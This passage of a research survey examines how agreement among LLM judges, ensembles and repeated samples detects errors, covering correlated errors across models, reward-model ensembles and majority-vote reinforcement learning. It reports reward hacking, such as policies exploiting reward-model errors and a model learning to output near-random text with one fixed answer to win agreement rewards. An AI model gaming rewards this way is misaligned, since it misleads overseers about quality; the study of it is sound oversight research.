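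The evidence is better for errors on which the judges agree. Ba and colleagues compared wrong and right verdicts for which every judge had cast the same vote. Vote entropy is zero for all such verdicts, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. SCUR averaged 0.693, compared with 0.610 for predictive entropy and 0.621 for the judges' average individual uncertainty. Among Chatbot Arena items with an average probability of at least 0.8 for one answer, SCUR scored 0.676 and the best simpler measure scored 0.596. On such items in LLMBar, SCUR was close to chance, at 0.539.

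For most teams, the gain probably doesn't justify the complexity at first. SCUR needs token probabilities, which not every provider reveals, and a large batch of items to fit the model. Averaging the judges' probabilities over both answer orders is much simpler, and a team can add SCUR if it still finds more errors in a labelled sample. SCUR is most worth trying in a large evaluation where unanimous errors matter. In the safest half of the MMLU items, it left about a fifth fewer errors than predictive entropy, despite the small difference in AUROC.

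### A threshold with a guaranteed rate of agreement

SCUR ranks verdicts, but it doesn't estimate how often the accepted ones are wrong. Jung and colleagues use human labels to set a threshold that limits this error rate, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv do for classifiers. Their confidence score comes from a single judge, prompted five times with different example judgments, but the procedure works with other scores, including a panel's vote share:

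1. Collect human verdicts on a random sample of cases. They mostly used 500, and took the majority verdict where several people had labelled a case.
2. Start with a very high confidence threshold. Count the cases above it and how many of the judge's verdicts on them differ from the human ones.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. With an error level of 10%, this is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur at least 10% of the time.
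4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement and 200 cases are above the threshold. With 12 disagreements, the observed rate is 6% and the bound is 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 15, the observed rate is 7.5% but the bound is 10.5%, so it fails. Even with no disagreements, the bound is below 10% only if at least 22 cases are above the threshold.

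Testing many thresholds would normally increase the chance that a bad one, whose true disagreement rate exceeds the target, passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because the procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the highest bad one passes its test, which has a probability of at most 10%. So the chosen threshold meets the target in at least 90% of random samples. The guarantee applies to the average over accepted verdicts, so agreement may still be below 90% on some types of item.

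Guaranteeing a maximum error rate doesn't make a weak score useful. Kohli's panel had 29 errors among 319 unanimous verdicts, which gives an upper bound of about 11.5% on their error rate. The procedure would therefore reject even the unanimous verdicts at a target of 10%, and at 15% it would accept only those, which are 32% of all items.

Jung and colleagues did better on Chatbot Arena, although the data and task were different. Their system passed uncertain cases from cheaper judges to stronger ones. With a target of 15%, it accepted 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of runs. In a related test, they collected three to five human verdicts per case. On average, 90.2% of annotators supported the majority verdict on accepted cases and 81.5% on withheld ones, so people also disagreed on some of the withheld cases.

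Most of the gain from prompting a judge to imitate particular people came from averaging over different prompts. When GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, the probability GPT-4 gave its own verdict had an AUROC of 0.642 for detecting its errors. Using five prompts with real human judgments as examples raised this to 0.723, but five with randomly assigned judgments already reached 0.705.

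The guarantee no longer applies if new cases differ from the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by setting the threshold on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others. The system accepted slightly fewer cases but still met its target in more than 90% of runs. The test doesn't cover changes to the judge itself. If a provider updates the model or a team rewrites the rubric, the same confidence score may correspond to a different error rate, so the team needs to reset the threshold using human verdicts on the new judge's output.

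## How often do all members agree on the same wrong answer?

Comparing answers can't reveal an error that every member makes in the same way. In the example with five members, all five shared an error on 5% of questions, which made one in nine unanimous answers wrong. Published rates range from under 10% to almost 90%, depending on the models, the questions, and how researchers count a shared error.

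### Measures of shared error

For two models that answer the same questions, researchers mainly use these measures:

- **Joint failure rate:** the share of all questions on which both models are wrong.
- **Agreement when both are wrong:** the share of those questions on which they give the same wrong answer.
- **Chance-adjusted similarity:** how much more often the models agree than two independent models of the same accuracy would.

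The share of all questions on which two models give the same wrong answer equals their joint failure rate multiplied by how often they agree when both are wrong. Hepburn and colleagues call this share "wrong agreement" and use it to compare image classifiers.

The adjustment for chance is necessary because accurate models often agree even when their errors are independent. The table assumes four answer options, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones.

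| Accuracy of each model | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Total agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 8.3% | 33% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 3% | 52% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 0.3% | 81% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 0.08% | 90% |

Two models with 95% accuracy agree on 90% of the questions because both are usually right. In every row, when both models are wrong, they agree one third of the time.

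Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a chance-adjusted measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is calculated like the table's last column, but with each model's average probability for the right option in place of its accuracy. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

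CAPA does not measure shared errors directly. Here are two pairs of models that answer 100 questions, each with 90% accuracy and complete confidence:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 90 | 85 |
| Only one right | 0 | 10 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0 | 5 |
| κ | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Comparing the answers exposes every error in pair 1 but misses half of each model's errors in pair 2. Both pairs have the same κ because CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as on wrong ones. Tieman and Markou (2026) point out this limitation in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*.

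### An early test with 27 programs

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that independently written versions of a program would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* by having students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and running each program on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. The failures apparently coincided because some parts of the problem were hard for many of the programmers.

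### Rates for language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has the largest count for language models. It uses the published answers of 71 models on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard and 349 models on a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face. Each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by random choice | Pairs above random choice |
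| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |

The rate expected from random choice is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options. Some pairs of models almost always chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

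More accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8. Choosing models from different developers therefore reduces agreement on wrong answers, but the size of the reduction varies a lot between data sets.

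Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

These leaderboards mostly list models that developers have since replaced. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 87% may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, because it may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. By that measure, two models choosing at random among three wrong options would score 67% on average, and a question that only one model got wrong would always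 score 100%.

The majority answer of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If the models had the same average accuracy (about 75%) but made independent errors, their majority answer would have been right on about 98%, so shared errors removed most of the benefit of voting. Giving weak models an equal vote probably also lowered the majority's accuracy, since three other models beat it too.

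Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability must come from better models or outside sources rather than consensus. That is reasonable for choosing an answer, but the same votes worked better for flagging errors. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Even if they all chose the same wrong option each time, only 5% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The majority was wrong on about 48 questions, so flagging every split would catch at least 43 of these errors. But a person would have to review at least 205 of the 305 questions, a trade-off much like the nine-judge panel's.

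Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they take as a sign that capability matters more than shared training. However, they did not adjust for accuracy. If the models' errors were independent, Opus and Gemini would both be right on 79% of the questions, and Opus and Sonnet on 70%. Differences in accuracy alone could therefore explain the grouping.

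### Predicting which pairs fail together

Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, with five runs per question. For each pair of models, they compared every run of one with every run of the other. They then computed how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the comparisons in which at least one was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the science questions that Ding used to audit self-consistency, this share ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs.

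They then tried to predict shared errors from the way models write. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space was saved by compressing two models' texts together instead of separately. The saving is large when the texts contain similar sequences. They removed the part of the saving that also appeared with randomly shuffled text, since it reflects only how often each character occurs.

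Pairs with more similar texts shared more errors. On a scale where 0 is the expected rate and 1 the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the texts had almost no relation to shared errors, which averaged 0.14 for both the most and the least similar pairs.

This could help a team choose ensemble members without an answer key. But the rank correlation averaged only −0.22 after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether an ensemble chosen this way performs better.

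### Tempting options and hard questions

The cause of shared errors affects what a team can do about them. A model with different training data might expose a mistake that the other models learned from the same text, but adding another model may not help when a question has a very tempting wrong option.

Models can often agree on a wrong answer because one wrong option is especially tempting. Suppose 80% of all errors on a question go to one wrong option and 10% to each of the other two. If two models are both wrong and their errors are independent, they choose the same wrong option with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66%. The 60% average on HELM could therefore arise without any further similarity between the models, although the near-copies clearly have some.

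Tieman and Markou account for the fact that some wrong options are more tempting than others. They calculate the expected rate of shared errors between two models using how often wrong answers from the other 36 models match on the same questions. The actual rate was still higher by about 0.14 on average. But the calculation also assumes that the two models fail on independent sets of questions, and some questions are hard for all models.

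Hard questions alone could produce an even larger excess. Suppose two models are both wrong on the same 20% of questions and choose randomly among three wrong options. They would give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions that at least one of them misses. If their errors were independent, that rate would be 3.7%, so the excess on Tieman and Markou's scale would be 0.31. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines failing on the same questions with choosing the same wrong answer.

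Difficulty probably doesn't explain why more capable models are more alike, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. In the same preliminary analysis, the link between capability and similarity was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Mamba models, which have an unusual architecture, did not seem different enough to solve the problem.

### Common training and common shortcuts

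In the Colombian benchmark, only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question that depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the ruling being too recent for the models' training data. Models trained on text from before a change in the law can all give the same outdated answer, whichever company built them.

Other shared errors seem to come from shortcuts in handling the question format. All 15 models missed one question whose right answer was "both" and another whose right answer was "none". According to Manrique and colleagues, models tend to choose a concrete, plausible option instead. Asking for free-text answers would remove those options but make the answers harder to compare.

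Neither example shows how many shared errors overall come from training data or shortcuts. Measuring that would require training otherwise similar models on different text. The leaderboard studies could only compare already trained models, which differ in many ways at once.

### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys make right answers look like shared errors, so they can create a strong trend even when the models' real errors are independent. Suppose 3% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and the models' real errors fall evenly across the wrong options.

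| Real accuracy of both models | Questions on which both count as wrong | Same answer on these |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 17.8% | 36% |
| 95% | 3.1% | 89% |

The more accurate models make few real errors, so most of their apparent joint errors are on questions with a wrong answer key, where they usually agree on the right answer. In this example, agreement rises from 36% to 89% even though the models' real errors are no more alike. Wrong keys could therefore account for some of the trend Kim and colleagues found, particularly among the most accurate models. But they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on HELM even models of average accuracy agreed far more than this example predicts for models with 60% accuracy.

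Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly. They classified two as requiring a document that the prompt didn't include, one as ambiguous, one as concerning a contested doctrine and one as flawed because an option read "thirty percent (10%)". So at least half of the ten were doubtful tests of the models, even though reviewers had edited 93% of the benchmark's questions before approving them. A team that finds a unanimous error should check the question and its key before attributing the error to the models.

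Human ratings cause a similar problem for numerical answers by making models' errors look more correlated than they are. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants matched job descriptions, and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. But an unusually high or low human rating shifts the difference for every model in the same direction. If the human's idiosyncrasies vary as much as each model's own errors, the differences would have a correlation of 0.5 even if the models' errors were independent.

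### Errors that one model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most probable answer to each question and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

In tests of nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. They made about as many self-consistent errors, where the same wrong answer recurs across samples, as smaller models did, or slightly more. In these families, scaling up mainly removed the errors that disagreement between samples can detect.

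Tan and colleagues then tested error detectors on two kinds of test set. One contained right answers and self-consistent errors, and the other right answers and the same number of varying errors. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
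| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probes on two models' hidden states | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance at detecting the self-consistent errors. These errors hardly vary between samples, while some right answers vary more, so semantic entropy rates those right answers as more likely to be wrong.

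Hidden states are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small network trained on labelled answers to predict errors from those numbers. For the results in the table, Tan and colleagues trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other. When they trained and tested on the same set, the AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.81 with one model and 0.86 with two.

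In the two-model version, a second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe scores the answer using the second model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. Like cross-model perplexity, this takes one extra pass through the second model, but it also requires labelled answers and access to both models' hidden states, which companies usually don't provide for commercial models.

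The second model's capability mattered more than its developer. For science answers from Qwen2.5 7B, that model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC to 0.836 for Qwen and 0.845 for Llama. Adding one with about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. With the large Qwen model, the best weighting gave the 7B model's probe zero weight.

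Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The rates on HELM are much higher partly because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model is wrong on 30% of the questions the first model gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it repeats 18% of the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues also counted only errors that the second model repeated consistently, and they compared free-text answers, which have no fixed list of tempting options.

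### Confident errors despite knowing the answer

Models sometimes give confident wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then put a short, harmless text, such as a child's request for help with a school project, before each question and looked for new errors.

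For each model and measure of certainty, between 10% and 40% of errors scored above the threshold that best separated right answers from errors. Instruction tuning made this worse. In one test, the base version of Mistral 7B gave about a fifth of its errors a probability above 0.5, while the instruction-tuned version gave about a fifth of its errors a probability above 0.9.

Simhi and colleagues tested three filters that withhold uncertain answers. All three let many errors through, especially the one that compared repeated samples. The paper doesn't propose a detector, but the model had answered every question correctly without the introductory text, so asking again without it should expose many of these errors. Comparing answers given after two different introductions would be less reliable, because the same error can occur with both. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, 27% of the confident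 errors that occurred with at least one of two introductions occurred with both, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors.

Internal activations can help here too. In *HACK*, Simhi and a larger group trained probes on confident errors of this kind, and the probes outperformed existing methods for preventing them by 1% to 5%. They also changed the model's activations while it answered, to push it towards true answers. This corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, but less than 8% where it lacked the knowledge. A team would need other evidence for errors that come from a gap in knowledge.

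### Evidence from outside the models

Approval from another language model is not fully independent evidence that an answer is correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% vs. 41%). Across all nine judges, models that were more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key inflates the scores of less accurate models, because a shared error then counts as correct.

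A check that doesn't depend on the members' knowledge can be much more useful than another vote. Suppose an outside check in the five-member example catches 80% of the shared errors and accepts every right answer. Undetected shared errors would fall from 5% to 1% of all questions, and the share of accepted unanimous answers that are wrong would fall from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 41.

Retrieval can provide such a check by comparing an answer with a statute, a database or another source. When Manrique and colleagues asked for free-text legal answers, only about half of the provisions the models cited were correct. The rest were either the wrong provision or invented. Looking up an invented provision would show that it doesn't exist, however many models cited it. Retrieval can also supply a recent ruling that is missing from every model's training data. But it doesn't ensure that a model finds the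 right document or reads it correctly. Manrique and colleagues cite tests in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval answered 17% to 33% of questions wrongly.

Running a computer program against tests can expose an error that every member makes. Passing the tests is weaker evidence, because they cover only some inputs. The tests must also come from a reliable source. If a language model misreads the specification and then writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass because the tests contain the same mistake.

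Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions by fixed rules, so if five models make the same invalid step, it rejects all five proofs. But someone must first translate the problem into the checker's formal language. If the members all misread the problem in the same way, each can submit a valid proof of the wrong statement, and the checker will accept all of them.

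## What happens when answers are selected or trained for agreement?

When a system returns only answers that an ensemble accepts, it filters out errors the members disagree on, but not errors they all accept. The more candidates the system searches, the more likely it is to find an error that every member accepts.

Suppose a language model writes several candidate answers to a question, and five other models score each one. 20% of the candidates are right. Another 1% are wrong but so persuasive that all five models score them above the right answers. The other 79% are wrong, and each gets a low score from at least one model. The system returns the candidate with the highest minimum score, or nothing if every candidate has a low score from at least one model.

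| Candidates | Returns nothing | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Wrong among returned answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | 39% | 57% | 4% | 6% |
| 16 | 2% | 83% | 15% | 15% |
| 64 | 0% | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| 256 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 92% |

All five models approve every returned answer, so their disagreement is as low with 256 candidates as with one. The error rate rises because the system picks the highest-scoring candidate, and the persuasive errors score highest. If it picked at random among the approved candidates, 5% of its answers would be wrong no matter how many candidates it searched.

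An ensemble still does better than a single scoring model. Suppose each model, on its own, also overrates another 5% of the candidates. With 16 candidates, a system that relied on one model would return a wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with 15% for the ensemble. With 256 candidates, both would nearly always be wrong.

### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

A reward model is trained to score answers, usually on pairs in which a person marked the better one. Developers use its scores to choose the best of several answers, or to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimization when the language model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

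Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of five reward models:

- take the mean
- take the lowest score
- take the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement

Suppose the models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.8. The first answer has the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.8. The second ranks higher if we use the lowest score, 2.8 to 2, or the variance penalty with λ at 0.5, because the first answer's variance of 4 reduces its score from 3 to 1.

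The experiments used models that are small by today's standards. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote the answers, and most of the reward models had 44 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training pairs in place of human judges. In some tests, the researchers reversed 25% of these labels to imitate human disagreement.

When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, final quality was up to about 30% higher with ensembles than the average with single reward models, and up to about 75% higher with the reversed labels. With those labels, quality eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used either of the two cautious rules.

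In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules on their own reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. When Coste and colleagues added a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original language model, the rules prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality.

With reversed labels, the variance between reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean score, but only about 20% when training also penalized variance. Low variance after training with the penalty is weak evidence of quality, because the penalty directly rewards low variance. The test also couldn't reveal errors that the simulated judge shared with the ensemble, because the judge's scores defined quality.

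### Different pretraining or different fine-tuning

Coste and colleagues built an ensemble of reward models that all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether this matters in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

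The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about answers that one of them had selected. In one test, a reward model with 3 billion parameters selected the summary it scored highest out of 64. It scored that summary 2.21 points above a random one. The gap was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points, about a quarter smaller than the original, when scored by models from other runs.

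Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds also selected better summaries. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original language model in 90.0% of cases, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models.

The gap was wider in reinforcement learning. The next table shows the average score the larger model gave a chat assistant trained on the mean score of an ensemble of the smallest reward models. A weaker penalty lets the assistant move further from its original behaviour.

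| Penalty weight | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Different pretraining delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The larger model was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it may also have missed some reward hacking. A separate language model, used as a second judge, detected more of it.

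Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the answers that every ensemble member rewarded. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After training with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages, while summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers suggest that training moved the answers so far from the human examples that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

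### Later work on reward ensembles

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is a member's score and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the result is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, a β of 1 gives 2.2. But if all five members score a bad answer at 7, the formula gives 7 for every β, so changing β can't correct an error that all the members share.

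According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes them as too computationally demanding for training large language models and instead estimates uncertainty with a single calibrated model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where ensemble members or human annotators disagree. It reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but the experiments used simple grid worlds, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

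*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that a cautious training method, which keeps a reasoning model close to a reference model, can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on its own new answers.

### A model's own majority answer as the reward

Reinforcement learning can also reward agreement directly, without a reward model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without seeing the answers:

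1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Treat the most common answer as correct.
3. Train on 32 of the samples, with a reward of 1 for those that match it and 0 for the rest.
4. Repeat with the updated model.

The accuracy of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. It fell slightly on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B improved less on AIME, from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

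At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that most samples were wrong in different ways, so they correctly received no reward. Suppose 15% of samples give the same wrong answer, 5% give the right one, and the rest give various other wrong answers. The rewards are then correct for 80% of the samples, but the only rewarded answer is wrong, so training on this question alone would make that answer more common.

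The model can still improve because it learns from many questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a question's own contribution explained less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. If wrong majority answers push the model in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel out over a large batch, while the effects of right majority answers add up.

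To test this, they reversed some correct rewards and compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the update from correct rewards, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random gave a score of about 1. Reversing 20% by a single rule that favoured short wrong answers and penalized long right ones lowered the score to 0.29. The update from majority-vote rewards on the same answers scored 1.00.

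This explains how training can correct some wrong majorities. Of 66 difficult problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was originally wrong, the majority was right on 13 after 20 training steps on other problems. But most of the improvement was in single answers. On MATH-500, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points, while the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose by 2.6. When training rewarded correct answers instead, single-answer accuracy rose by 26.2 points and majority accuracy by 9.9.

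### Confident wrong answers and collapse

Enough training on the same question can make one answer dominate. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority rewards drive the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether it is right or wrong. That proof considers one question in isolation. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, add that chance in the first few votes can decide between two close answers. In one of their simulations, the initial runner-up won 30% of the time. They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions. Once an answer reached a probability of 95%, no other answer overtook it on any of the 1,792 questions they followed through longer training.

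Selecting or training for agreement removes the variation that repeated sampling relies on. Five samples will then usually agree even on a wrong answer, as they do at a low sampling temperature.

Longer training on many questions can cause a more general collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied majority rewards to 17,398 mathematics problems. Accuracy on other tests at first rose about as fast as it did when training rewarded correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the majority reward jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem.

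*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, answering a science question, correctly worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated science question about a wheel. All its samples agreed on each question, so they received the full reward.

### What separates improvement from collapse

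Majority rewards work best when the model already often finds the right answer. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse over three passes through the data by using only the third of problems on which the model's answers agreed most before training. This is a sensible use of self-consistency, but it also keeps problems on which the model repeats the same wrong answer.

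The amount and variety of training also matter. Wilson and colleagues expect failures where the same misconception affects many questions, or where training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. But training on a small set of questions doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 AIME questions, it came to give the same answer each time to nearly every question, and then learning almost stopped. Accuracy stayed high, but agreement could no longer identify the remaining errors.

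Two other precautions helped in their experiments. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set, which needed only 1% of the problems. The other was to take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed, which prevented collapse with similar performance. However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed answers gave much less of the useful training signal than new ones, even though they were nearly as accurate.

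More samples can correct a majority vote that is wrong by chance, but they can't help when the model's most probable answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that one kind of majority-vote error generally can't be identified without outside supervision. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard that intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence by checking answers with tools before the vote.

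### Measuring disagreement again after training

A threshold or AUROC measured before training for agreement may not hold afterward, because agreement can grow faster than accuracy even without a collapse. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the share of samples that match the majority (the majority reward) initially exceeded accuracy by 9 percentage points. The gap grew to 15 points with majority rewards but stayed at 9 to 10 when correct answers were rewarded. *From the Inside Out* (2026) likewise found that the majority's share grew much faster with majority rewards on AIME, without a matching gain in accuracy.

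These averages don't show how much the AUROC falls, because it depends only on the order of the scores. To find out, a team would need to:

1. Set aside labelled questions that resemble future ones and play no part in training.
2. Sample answers before and after training with the same prompt, temperature and number of samples.
3. Compare the AUROC and the error rate among unanimous answers.
4. Set a new threshold using the trained model's answers.

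The labelled set needs enough unanimous answers to give a precise error rate. The team should repeat the test during training because a collapse can happen suddenly.

For an ensemble of reward models, people should grade the answers the ensemble selected, because accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show how accurate its members are on unusually high-scoring ones. A separately pretrained reward model that plays no part in training can help find suspicious answers between rounds of human grading. But if developers keep using its scores to choose training runs, they will start to select for its errors too.
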